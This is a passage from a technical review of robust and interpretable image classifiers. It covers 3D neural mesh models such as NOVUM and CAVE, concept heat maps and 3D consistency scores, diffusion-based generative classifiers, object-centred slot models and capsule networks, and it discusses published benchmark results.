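The pose labels that link NOVUM's Gaussians to its training photographs are slow to collect. For ImageNet3D, Ma and colleagues first chose a 3D computer model for each of 200 classes and aligned the models so that, for instance, the wheels of ambulances and forklifts pointed the same way. They then trained 30 annotators, who had to pass a test before starting. For each of 86,000 objects, the annotators set the position, the distance and three angles in a web tool. The labels for eleven classes still weren't accurate enough, and the team sent them back for correction, so the experiments use the other 189.

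ImageNet, which needs only class labels, has about 15 times as many training photographs. 3D models also can't easily manage with pose labels for only a few classes. When Ma and colleagues trained models on 63 classes and tested them on 137 others, ResNet-50 estimated the pose to within 30° on 37.1% of the images, and the sphere model did so on only 29.5%. A ResNet-50 trained with pose labels for the new classes reached 53.6%.

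A pretrained pose estimator is the most practical substitute for pose annotations so far. With poses from Orient-Anything, NOVUM lost only 1.6 points on OOD-CV and 2.6 on ImageNet3D. CAVE, the version with clustered features, lost nearly 4 points on each. Pham and colleagues measured how often the estimator's angles were close to the annotated ones in the training photographs.

| | PASCAL3D+, within 30° | PASCAL3D+, within 10° | ImageNet3D, within 30° | ImageNet3D, within 10° |
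|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal angle | 93.9% | 71.6% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Elevation | 98.8% | 86.3% | 79.9% | 51.3% |
| Rotation in the image plane | 99.1% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 90.1% |

The horizontal angle is the least accurate part of the pose estimate, especially on ImageNet3D, where it is wrong by more than 60° for 28% of the photographs. Many of the failures involve symmetric objects. On PASCAL3D+, the average error is 20° for dining tables but only 7° for cars. Some of these errors may reflect a different choice of which side counts as the front, which would help explain why such poor estimates harm classification so little.

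Filtering out the bad pose estimates would be an obvious improvement, but the estimator's confidence is little help, because Pham and colleagues found that it was high for both right and wrong estimates. The method also still depends partly on 3D data, since Orient-Anything learned from rendered images of 3D models, whose poses are known. However, using its estimates removes the need to annotate the photographs that the classifier learns from.

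*DINeMo* (2025) trains a neural mesh model without pose labels or any other 3D annotations. It uses features from the pretrained transformer DINOv2 to guess which point on the mesh each part of a photograph shows. Its predecessors computed these matches from pose labels.

Leonhard Sommer and colleagues trained models on videos in which the camera moves around an object, first in a 2024 paper on pose estimation and then in 2025 with Common3D. Neighbouring frames show the same part from slightly different angles, so the camera's motion links the views. Common3D also learns a shape that can deform to fit different members of a class.

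All three methods are designed to estimate poses or match parts between images, and their main experiments don't test whether a classifier trained this way is robust. The results with Orient-Anything are the best available evidence on that, and they suggest that rough matches might be enough.

*SAM 3D* (2026), which reconstructs an object's 3D shape from a single photograph, could be a newer source of labels. It combined human annotators with models to label shape, texture and pose on a much larger scale than before. The reconstructions would need a common orientation within each class to be useful for training NOVUM, because a good 3D model of one bus doesn't show which end matches the front of another.

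### Shapes, scenes and classes not covered

Each class in NOVUM has one fixed shape. Jesslen and colleagues consider this a weakness for classes whose members vary a lot, and suggest letting the shape deform. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* describes a method that does this, fitting both the pose and the shape of a mesh to the image before classifying the object. This may not improve classification, though, because a deformable mesh may also fit objects of the wrong class better.

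Objects that bend, such as cats, are harder to handle because a single pose label can't describe how their parts are arranged. Ma and colleagues left out animals, clothes and food for this reason, and left out objects such as wind chimes because their shapes vary too much. Pham and colleagues also leave people and other non-rigid classes to future work. NOVUM might tolerate some bending because it doesn't check the arrangement of parts when it classifies an image, but training would still need a way to match a cat's ear in one photograph to its ear in another.

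The models are also designed for images with one main object. NOVUM adds up matches over the whole feature map, so if an image contains both a bus and a car, each raises the score of its own class, and the model will usually choose the larger or clearer one. In images with several objects of the same class, Pham and colleagues found that CAVE sometimes recognised parts on all of them and sometimes only on the central one. They suggest running an object detector first and classifying each detected region separately. The result would then depend on the detector, which may also fail in fog or when something hides the object.

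None of these studies tests a 3D model of this type on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The computation needed for training is not the only obstacle, because about 400 of those classes are animals, including more than 100 breeds of dog. The largest tests cover 188 or 189 classes of rigid objects, and researchers altered or generated most of the unfamiliar images by computer. The evidence from real photographs with unusual weather, textures and contexts comes from the 10 classes of OOD-CV.

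## What the 3D models reveal about their decisions

Each of NOVUM's matches links a cell of the feature map either to a known spot on the class's box, such as the front left wheel of the bus, or to the background. The matches therefore show both where the evidence was and what the network identified it as. Tracing an ordinary pooled class score back to the cells that produced it shows only where the evidence was.

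### Reading the matches

Jesslen and colleagues picture these matches by giving every spot on the box its own colour and painting each cell in the colour of the Gaussian it matched, more brightly for stronger matches. Cells that matched the background stay unpainted. If a dog hides the middle of a bus, the colours should change smoothly across the visible parts of the bus, with a gap where the dog is. When the program compares the same photograph with the box of a wrong class, the colours are patchy.

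NOVUM's class score does not depend on how the matches are arranged, so when neighbouring cells still match neighbouring Gaussians, the network has probably identified the parts correctly.

The evidence for these maps is a set of examples, including four photographs that ViT-B/16 misclassified, rather than a count of how often the maps are right. NOVUM gets the pose wrong about three times in four on objects in unusual poses, so many of the colours in their maps are probably misplaced. Kortylewski and colleagues made a similar case earlier for CompositionalNets, whose predictions a person can read as detected parts, located occluders and a viewpoint. They also checked the occluder maps against the occluders' true positions.

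Pham and colleagues object that NOVUM remains opaque despite its maps. Each class has about 1,130 Gaussians, and each Gaussian represents a small spot that nobody would name. A full account of one decision would list 8,000 cells and the Gaussian that each one matched, which would be accurate but impossible for a person to check. The objection is a little overstated for the coloured maps, because viewers can group neighbouring spots into parts by eye. It is stronger against attempts to say how much each part contributed, because NOVUM has no unit that corresponds to a part.

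### From a thousand Gaussians to 20 concepts

In CAVE, the 20 clusters for each class serve as larger units, which Pham and colleagues call concepts. The method starts from a trained model of NOVUM's type, with an ellipsoid for each class, and continues as follows:

1. The program discards Gaussians that were visible in fewer than 10% of the training photographs, since their features rest on little data.
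2. For each class, k-means clustering sorts the remaining Gaussian features into 20 groups. It alternates between assigning each feature to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its group.
3. The 20 centres h₁ to h₂₀ replace the Gaussians, and the score for class y becomes S(y) = Σᵢ maxⱼ fᵢ·hⱼ(y).
4. To explain a prediction, the program traces each concept's contribution back to the pixels.

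Extracting concepts with k-means, principal component analysis or non-negative matrix factorisation gave almost the same accuracy on PASCAL3D+ (between 99.2% and 99.4%). Pham and colleagues preferred k-means because it assigns each Gaussian to exactly one concept, whereas the other two describe each Gaussian as a blend of several.

The clustering uses only the features, not the Gaussians' positions on the ellipsoid. Most concepts still seem to form compact regions, but two distant places that look alike can end up in one concept. For boats, one concept marks only the stern in some photographs and both ends of the hull in others.

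The scoring formula also has no background term, so it matches every cell to some concept of every class. A patch of road whose best match to the bus is 0.2 still adds 0.2 to the bus's score. NOVUM's maps can show that a region matched nothing on the object, but in CAVE a reader has to infer this from a weak match.

### Tracing a concept back to the pixels

A cell of the feature map depends on a large area of the photograph, so knowing which cells matched a concept doesn't establish which pixels mattered. CAVE uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an existing method that starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j in a layer divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

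Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢ′wᵢ′ⱼ ] Rⱼ, with the inner sum over all inputs i′ to unit j

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. The total relevance should stay the same at every layer, so that the relevance of the pixels adds up to the score.

The standard method loses some relevance when applied to CAVE, because two of CAVE's operations have no ordinary weights. The first stacks feature maps from different depths of the network, and Pham and colleagues split the relevance according to which map each entry came from. The second is the matching itself, where they assign all of a cell's relevance to its feature vector and divide it among the entries in proportion to their contributions to the dot product. If the similarity is 0.8 and one entry contributes 0.2 of it, that entry gets a quarter of the relevance.

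With these changes the total is almost perfectly constant, and less relevance falls on backgrounds and occluders. But conservation is a weak test, because a method that spread the score evenly over the whole photograph would also conserve it without explaining anything. A more direct test would be to blank out the highlighted pixels and measure how far the score falls.

### Measuring localisation, coverage and 3D consistency

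The resulting heat map, or attribution, divides a concept's contribution among all the pixels. Pham and colleagues judge the heat maps with three measures, two of which need photographs in which people have outlined the object or its parts.

Localisation measures the overlap between a concept's heat map and the annotated part that fits it best, with more weight on strongly highlighted pixels. A perfect match scores 1. Because the best-fitting part is chosen separately for each image, a concept can mark the door in one photograph and the wheel in the next and still score well.

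Object coverage is the share of all the concepts' combined attribution that falls on the object. Under this formula, a score of 0.80 means that 80% of the attribution is on the object. Pham and colleagues instead describe it as concepts that cover about 80% of the object, but a set of concepts that all highlighted one wheel would score 1 without covering the rest of the object.

3D consistency, their new measure, tests whether a concept stays in the same place on the object from one photograph to the next. It needs no part labels. The program places a CAD model of the class in the pose of the photographed object, projects the heat map onto it, and records how much attribution lands on each triangle of the model's surface. If Ω(x) is the list of these amounts for image x, and the concept appears in n images, then

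3D-C = 1 − (1 / 2n²) Σ ‖Ω(x) − Ω(x′)‖₁, over all pairs of different images x and x′

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all triangles. Suppose one concept's attribution falls on three areas of a bus in two photographs:

| | Front left wheel | Door | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

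The differences add up to 0.4, and half of that is 0.2, so the two photographs agree to the extent of 0.8. This is also the share of attribution that they have in common (0.5 on the wheel and 0.3 on the door). If the second heat map covered only the rear wheel, the agreement would be 0. The score for a concept is close to the average agreement over all pairs. (The formula divides by n², slightly more than the number of pairs, which matters in a two-image example but hardly at all with hundreds of images.)

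### Results

The comparison includes two kinds of method besides CAVE. ICE and CRAFT look for recurring patterns in the activations of an already trained network, in this case NOVUM. LF-CBM and the prototype networks ProtoPNet, TesNet, MGProto and PIP-Net have concepts built into the classifier. CAVE's scores come from the version trained on estimated poses.

| | Localisation | Coverage | 3D-C, PASCAL3D+ | 3D-C, ImageNet3D | 3D-C, occluded | 3D-C, OOD-CV |
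|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVE | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| NOVUM with ICE | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NOVUM with CRAFT | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| LF-CBM | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| TesNet | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| MGProto | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
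| PIP-Net | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

CAVE has the best score in every column, though its leads in localisation and in consistency under occlusion are small. In absolute terms the consistency is modest. A score of 0.40 means that two photographs share, on average, about 40% of a concept's attribution. (The formula as printed scales the attribution before the projection, which would give high scores to concepts that mostly highlight the background. PIP-Net's low scores suggest that the code does something else.)

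CAVE's consistency drops from 0.40 on PASCAL3D+ to 0.24 on OOD-CV, partly because OOD-CV lacks the two classes that are most consistent on PASCAL3D+, bottles (0.69) and television monitors (0.80). The other ten classes average about 0.34 on PASCAL3D+, so the drop on the classes both datasets share is roughly 0.10. Consistency for bicycles falls from 0.24 to 0.16. In some of the failures, a concept that normally marks the front wheel also activates on the back wheel when the perspective is extreme or the bicycle is badly bent.

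Under the heaviest occlusion the average is 0.20, excluding aeroplanes, boats, buses and trains. The measure ignores any concept that appears in fewer than half of a class's test images, which left no concepts to measure in these four classes.

Much of CAVE's lead may come from how it draws heat maps. When Pham and colleagues kept the same concepts but used standard relevance propagation, consistency on PASCAL3D+ fell from 0.40 to 0.29, almost the same as for NOVUM with ICE. Two other heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, gave 0.27 and 0.35. The rivals used their own developers' published visualisations, and a better heat-map method might raise their scores too. Each score in the table therefore depends on both the concepts and the heat-map method, so the comparison can't isolate the quality of the concepts.

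The ImageNet3D consistency score of 0.40 is also odd, because the estimated horizontal angles were more than 30° off for about half of the training photographs, yet a version trained on annotated poses scores only 0.43. The ellipsoid isn't essential either, since a sphere with annotated poses scores 0.39 in the shape comparison. Concepts may stay in place largely because the same part tends to look the same, with only rough help from the 3D links.

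### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Researchers often assume that interpretable models must be less accurate or less robust. The next table gives classification accuracy for CAVE, NOVUM, and CAVE's three strongest interpretable rivals on OOD-CV, excluding ProtoPNet.

| | PASCAL3D+ | ImageNet3D | Occluded, average | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 98.4% | 83.3% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| MGProto | 97.2% | 64.2% | 73.8% | 72.3% |
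| TesNet | 97.6% | 77.9% | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| CAVE, estimated poses | 99.0% | 84.6% | 76.8% | 80.3% |
| CAVE, annotated poses | 99.4% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| NOVUM, annotated poses | 99.5% | 88.3% | 81.7% | 81.3% |

With annotated poses, CAVE matches NOVUM's accuracy with 98% fewer units, so making this type of model easier to interpret caused essentially no loss of accuracy. On OOD-CV, CAVE scores 2.7 points higher than NOVUM, though not higher than the 85.2% reported in NOVUM's original paper. CAVE's predictions are also more confident, likely because NOVUM has over a thousand Gaussians per class, so even a wrong class usually has one that resembles a given cell, while CAVE's 20 averages per class produce fewer accidental matches.

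Without annotated poses, CAVE scores 7 points higher on OOD-CV than LF-CBM, the best of its interpretable rivals there, though some of the lead may come from CAVE's larger input images. The lead is only 1.3 points on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet3D. The rivals show no trade-off among themselves. For example, TesNet and MGProto localise equally well but differ by 10 points under occlusion.

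Parts can also serve as an accurate intermediate step without a 3D model. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns 1,024 part concepts on top of the pretrained transformer DINOv2, without class labels. The method represents each image with at most 16 of these concepts, plus codes for how each part looks. A simple classifier using this representation scored 83.2% on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for one using DINOv2's own features. Removing the appearance codes lowered accuracy by 12 points. These tests used ordinary photographs, so they measure the loss in accuracy but not robustness.

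### Faithful explanations and understandable ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. CAVE's explanation is faithful at the level of cells, because the totals for the 20 concepts add up exactly to the class score. ICE and CRAFT only approximate what NOVUM computes. But the model picks the class with the highest score, and a heat map of bus concepts doesn't show how much worse the same cells matched the car. Subtracting the car's matches from the bus's, cell by cell, would show this.

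People may not understand CAVE's explanations, because its concepts have no names. Each concept is an average of feature vectors, and a viewer has to guess its meaning from heat maps, whereas LF-CBM attaches words to its concepts and ProtoPNet shows a typical patch from a training photograph. Pham and colleagues call CAVE's approach implicit interpretability. Neither they nor Jesslen and colleagues tested their explanations on users, so claims that people find these models easier to understand are based on pictures the developers chose or generated.

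Studies of similar methods suggest that such explanations may not help people spot wrong predictions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet, on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for one image, each with its explanation but without class names, and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their judgments of which image patches were similar also differed from the prototype networks' output. *EPIC* (2025), which uses prototypes to explain already trained networks, also found that users had trouble spotting wrong predictions.

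*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the first study's design. It argues that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that participants should have seen how strongly each prototype matched. The second point matters for CAVE, where a weak match means something very different from a strong one.

The most relevant positive result comes from Pardyl and colleagues, who showed 120 people examples of a concept and asked them to pick the matching region in a new image from four options. They chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ and 60% for PIP-Net. In Pham and colleagues' tests, PIP-Net has the lowest 3D consistency, and none on OOD-CV. People may therefore be able to follow concepts that score badly on 3D consistency, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two studies used different images and probably different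 backbones.

### Applying a 3D measure to models without 3D alignment

For example, a concept might mark whichever bicycle wheel is clearer, the front one in half of the photographs and the back one in the other half. A person would call this concept "wheel", but it would mark the same wheel in two random photographs only half the time, so it would score about 0.5 at best. The measure rewards telling the two wheels apart, which CAVE is trained to do and the other two models are not. The low scores of TesNet and ProtoPNet show that their concepts move around on the object more than CAVE's do, but not that the concepts are meaningless.

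A high score also has limits, because a concept that always covered the same arbitrary strip of door, window and roof would score close to 1 even though nobody would recognise it as a part. The measure also uses a standard CAD model for each class, and the same spot on that model can be different parts on different objects, such as the rear roof of an estate car and the open bed of a pickup. *Gen3DOrient* (2026), which learns 3D features for estimating orientation, gives the same caveat about its own results and does not assume that two parts correspond just because they share coordinates.

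Differences between classes are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Monitors score 0.80 and boats 0.17, perhaps because most photographs of a monitor show the same flat face, while boats vary in shape and can look alike at both ends. 3D consistency is most useful for comparing models trained with the same kind of alignment, or one model under different conditions. Localisation and coverage are fairer for comparisons with 2D models because they don't depend on a 3D model. By these measures, CAVE keeps far more of its attribution on the object than the other models do, but it matches the parts that people have outlined only slightly better than TesNet and MGProto.

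## Generative and object-centred models without explicit 3D shape

NOVUM classifies images almost as well with a sphere as with a detailed model of each object, so a classifier might be robust with weaker structure and no 3D model. Some classifiers have to account for the whole image rather than a few distinguishing features. Others describe a scene object by object, or build the effect of rotating an image into the network. None of these needs pose labels. But their developers have mostly tested them on different benchmarks from those used for the 3D models, so few of the scores are directly comparable.

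### Classifying an image by removing noise

A generative classifier learns how probable an image x is under each class y and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) P(y)

CompositionalNets apply this idea to feature maps. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, applied it to whole images with diffusion models, the type of image generator that *CNS-Bench* uses to add snow to its pictures. They trained each model to remove noise from images whose class it was given. To classify a new image, the program works as follows:

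1. It adds random noise ε to the image, which gives xₜ = √aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) ε. The number aₜ sets how much of the image remains.
2. For each class y, the network estimates the noise from xₜ and y.
3. The program repeats this with about 100 samples of noise and averages the squared error for each class: E(x, y) = average of ‖ε_θ(xₜ, y) − ε‖².
4. It predicts the class with the lowest average error.

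A low error means, approximately, that the image is probable under that class. If all classes are equally common, the class with the lowest error is therefore the most probable one.

Generative training may leave less room for shortcuts. Once an ordinary classifier relies on water to recognise boats, its loss is close to zero, so it learns little more about hulls. A diffusion model has to estimate the noise over both the water and the hull, and detecting the water doesn't help much with the hull.

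Li and colleagues compared their models with ResNets on four image benchmarks, training both from scratch. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people in the training set are men. The shifted score for these two benchmarks is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, such as blond men. Camelyon17 tests classifiers on tumour images from a new hospital. FMoW tests them on satellite images from a later period, and its score is the accuracy in the worst region.

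| | ResNet, ID | Generative, ID | ResNet, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier has the highest accuracy on every shifted test, but its biggest gain, 47 points on Waterbirds, isn't a gain in effective robustness. It is also much more accurate on familiar Waterbirds images, and when Li and colleagues plotted the two accuracies against each other, it fell on the same trend as the ResNets. The same was true on FMoW. The generative classifier rose above the trend on CelebA, on two benchmarks made from ImageNet in which the test images show different subtypes of each class from the training images, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy.

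On CelebA, a simple alternative nearly matched the generative classifier on the worst group. A ResNet trained by sampling the two classes equally scored 68.9%, half a percentage point lower, and it scored 3 points higher on familiar images.

The diffusion models also had some advantages unrelated to how they classify. They have 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for a ResNet-50, although larger ResNets did no better. They also work on compressed images, and the network that compresses them was pretrained on other images. With a simple compression learned only from the benchmark's images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy on Camelyon17's new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. The pretrained compression may therefore explain part of the Waterbirds gain, but 61.7% is still nearly twice the ResNet's score.

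A fifth benchmark, on detecting toxic online comments, allowed a cleaner test because all the models had the same architecture. A model trained to predict the label from the text scored 35.7% on the worst group. Also training the model to predict the text barely changed this score (35.4%). Training a model to predict the text from the label raised it to 61.4%, but lowered the score on familiar comments by about 12 points. This suggests that the direction of prediction matters, not just the additional training in modelling the input.

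### When generative classifiers lose

A generative classifier can still use the background. A model of boats learns to generate water around them, so a street behind a boat raises that model's error. The choice between "boat" and "car" then depends on whether the hull fits the car model worse than the street fits the boat model.

Li and colleagues studied this trade-off in a simplified problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One core feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation σ, a shortcut feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand other features contain only noise. They compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that models each class as a bell curve. At σ = 0.15, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression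 needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

The advantage therefore depends on the object's own features being more consistent than the shortcut. That probably holds for hair colour, but it is less obvious for a bus, which looks very different from the side than from above. None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of unfamiliar poses or occlusion.

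Classification is also very slow. With 100 noise samples per class, a two-class problem takes 200 passes through the network for each image. For FMoW, which has 62 classes, the program uses 100 samples for every class and then 400 more for each of the five best classes, which makes 8,200 passes per image. Li and colleagues call this amount of computation "impractically high". NOVUM, by comparison, needs one pass through its backbone per image.

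### A penguin in the desert

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) defines compositional generalisation as the ability to perceive familiar things in combinations absent from the training images. An example is perceiving a penguin in a desert after seeing penguins only in the snow and deserts only with other animals.

Object-centred models describe each thing in a scene, such as a penguin or a desert, by its own block of numbers, called a slot. An unknown process f turns the slots into an image, x = f(z₁, …, z_K). A generative method learns a decoder that imitates f, then searches for the slots that reproduce a given image. A non-generative method learns an encoder that maps the image directly to the slots.

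In the simplest version of the theory, the image is a sum with one term for each slot:

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K)

Changing one slot then has the same effect whatever the others contain, or in symbols ∂²f / ∂zₖ∂zₗ = 0 for any two different slots. Three familiar images are enough to determine a fourth:

penguin in desert = penguin in snow − camel in snow + camel in desert

A designer can impose this on a decoder by giving each slot its own network and adding the outputs. The same rule applies to every dataset and to combinations that nobody has photographed.

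Suppose an encoder learns from the same three images. It could learn to output "penguin" whenever an image contains a penguin's outline, or only when snow surrounds that outline. Both rules are correct on all three images, but the second fails on a penguin in the desert. To exclude the second rule, the designer would have to require that the output stay the same when a penguin's surroundings change from snow to desert. To specify that requirement, the designer would need to know which pixels would change and how, and the training images don't show this.

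Brady and colleagues prove more generally that the first and second derivatives of a correct encoder at a given image can take almost any values if the image has at least n³ pixel values, where n is how many numbers the slots contain in total. The derivatives are restricted only in the directions in which real images vary, and these are unknown for unseen combinations. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so the proof covers n up to 53. By the paper's count of equations and unknowns, the result should hold for n up to about 550.

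This theorem shows only that a designer can't guarantee an encoder's success with a fixed rule. Training might still lead an encoder to the right solution.

### Training from scratch, search and replay

Brady and colleagues tested this with photorealistic computer-generated images. Each image showed two animals, chosen from 32 kinds, in front of one of 10 backgrounds. They held back some combinations of animal and background, of animal and texture (such as a blue elephant), or of two animals. A prediction counts as correct only if both animals and the background are right. Slot Attention, in the first row, is a module in which slots compete for regions of the image.

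| Encoder, trained from scratch | New background | New texture | New pair of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, with labels | 0.002% | 53.2% | 98.0% |
| Transformer, with labels | 0.008% | 64.8% | 95.9% |
| Transformer, trained without labels to reconstruct images | 7.9% | 56.3% | 99.9% |

All three score at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. An accuracy of 0.002% on 32,000 test images is less than one correct image, which is worse than guessing, so the encoders must have associated the animals very strongly with their backgrounds. New pairs of animals barely reduce accuracy. The animals never overlap in these images, and Brady and colleagues show that the constraint on an encoder is simpler when each pixel depends on only one slot.

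Starting from a pretrained backbone greatly improved accuracy on new backgrounds. DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which learned from much larger collections, helped more than backbones trained on ImageNet. The pattern was similar but weaker for new textures. The backbones also differ in architecture and training method, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the amount of data. They may well have learned from photographs of penguins in zoos and of all kinds of animals in deserts, in which case the test's combinations of animal and background were less new.

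The two generative methods, replay and search, build on the model in the last row, which already has a decoder. Replay randomly combines slots from different training images and decodes them into a new image, such as a penguin in the desert. It then trains the encoder to recover the slots from that image. Search runs at test time. It starts from the encoder's estimate of the slots and adjusts them by gradient descent until the decoded image matches the input, much as render-and-compare adjusts a pose. It also favours slots that the classifier labels confidently.

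Replay raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4%, and search raised it further. Replay doesn't work for new textures because an animal and its texture share a slot, so the program can't recombine them. Search alone still clearly improved accuracy on new textures.

These gains are large and required no extra images, but the constraint from the theory seems to account for little of them. Replay still reached 78.5% with a more flexible decoder that lacked the constraint. Slots appear to matter more, since search helped much less when the decoder had no slots.

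Replay also resembles the copy-paste augmentation used by the OOD-CV challenge's winning team, since both train the network on familiar objects in new surroundings. Brady and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary classifier trained with pasted cut-outs, so it's hard to say how much of the gain requires a learned decoder and how much comes from changing the backgrounds.

Search is also slow. Each step takes about 215 milliseconds for a batch of 32 images, and a full search takes 750 steps, or about 5 seconds per image. Replay adds no time at test, but it took 15,000 training steps of 170 milliseconds each, or about 43 minutes. The decoder makes each step of the main training take nearly seven times as long.

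### How far the assumptions reach real photographs

Simple addition fails when one thing is in front of another. Where the penguin covers the background, the sum above gives penguin − snow + desert, but the right answer is just penguin. Brady and colleagues therefore allow extra polynomial terms of limited degree in which slots interact. They acknowledge that complex shadows and reflections may not fit this form.

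They also assume that an image determines its slots. Strong occlusion breaks this assumption too, because if a dog hides most of a bus, many different buses are consistent with the picture. The assumptions therefore exclude one of the conditions in which ordinary classifiers fail worst.

The theory is also limited to new combinations of slots whose individual contents all appeared in training. OOD-CV's unusual contexts may fall outside this limit, since a network trained on ordinary street scenes may never have seen a hot dog, with or without a car. Unfamiliar poses are even harder for the theory to cover. If the pose belongs to the same slot as the bus, an unseen view is new content, not a new combination. If the pose had its own slot, it would affect every pixel of the bus, a much stronger interaction than the theory is meant for.

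Brady and colleagues did not test on real photographs, because a fair test requires knowing everything each image contains. Their results are good evidence that encoders trained on little data confuse objects with their surroundings. It is unclear whether a decoder would fix this in street scenes.

### Models that divide a scene into slots

The experiments above asked for a particular number of slots and trained a decoder to use them. Slot-based models more generally try to discover the objects in unlabelled images. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes a common design, in which a frozen DINOv2 backbone computes the feature map and Slot Attention groups its cells. In simplified form, cell i gives slot k the weight

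aᵢₖ = exp(fᵢ·sₖ) / Σ exp(fᵢ·sₖ′), with the sum over all slots k′

Each cell's weights add up to one, so a slot can take a larger share of a cell only if other slots take less. Every slot then moves towards the weighted average of its cells, and the process repeats, typically three times. Ideally one slot ends up representing the bus, another the dog in front of it and a third the street. This could help with occlusion by keeping the dog's features out of the description of the bus, although a classifier would still have to recognise the bus from its visible half.

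Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, found conditions that guarantee such slots generalise to new combinations, which many researchers had expected to happen automatically. The training images must include every state of each object, though not every combination, and each pixel must depend on only one object. The decoder must render each slot separately and add the results. The model must also reconstruct the training images perfectly, and its encoder must recover the right slots from images that the decoder renders from recombined slots. The idea of replay comes from this last condition.

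They tested the conditions on pictures of two simple shapes on a black background, measuring how well the slots captured each shape's properties (1 is perfect). Standard Slot Attention scored 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.81 on new ones. A decoder that adds its output images together raised the score on new combinations only to 0.83. Training on recombined slots raised it to 0.92, and removing the slots' random starting point raised it to 0.94. As in the later experiments with animals, training on new combinations helped much more than the form of the decoder.

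The guarantee also does not cover the masks that let these models handle overlapping objects. A standard slot decoder produces a mask for each slot, and the masks compete for every pixel so that one object can cover another. This violates the guarantee's assumption that each slot is drawn separately.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared slots with the pretrained features from which they are made. They trained networks to answer questions about computer-generated scenes and reserved a fifth of the possible objects for the test. Each object is a combination of properties such as shape, size and material, and the harder versions show fewer combinations in training. One network received DINOv2's 256 feature vectors for each image, and the other received seven slots computed from them. The table gives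 accuracy on the unseen objects in CLEVRTex, one of three sets of scenes.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 features, small answering network | 69.5% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Slots, small answering network | 76.5% | 71.1% | 55.6% |
| DINOv2 features, larger answering network | 85.4% | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| Slots, larger answering network | 82.5% | 73.3% | 55.5% |

On CLEVRTex, slots help the small network considerably, but the larger network loses most of that advantage. On the other two sets of scenes, switching to slots changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +1.6 points. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots generalise better when data, variety or computing power is limited. The CLEVRTex results support this conclusion, but it somewhat overstates the results on the other two sets.

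Accuracy on familiar objects and accuracy on unseen objects had a correlation above 0.9 across all the models. As with ordinary image classifiers, much of the difference between models on new data reflects how good they are in general. When training included few combinations, even a network that received the true properties of every object had trouble with new combinations, so better image features can't solve the whole problem.

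These results concern questions about artificial scenes, not the classification of photographs. The slot models also need DINOv2 for their features, so they add to large-scale pretraining more than they replace it.

### Capsule networks

Capsule networks were an earlier attempt to build the relation between parts and wholes into a classifier. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the best-known version in 2017. A capsule is a small vector uᵢ that describes a possible part, and a learned matrix turns it into a vote for each class:

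ûⱼ|ᵢ = uᵢ Wᵢⱼ

A procedure called dynamic routing then gives more weight to votes that agree with one another. The idea is that a wheel and a window should both vote for a bus only if they are in the right relation to each other, which stays the same when the whole object moves or turns.

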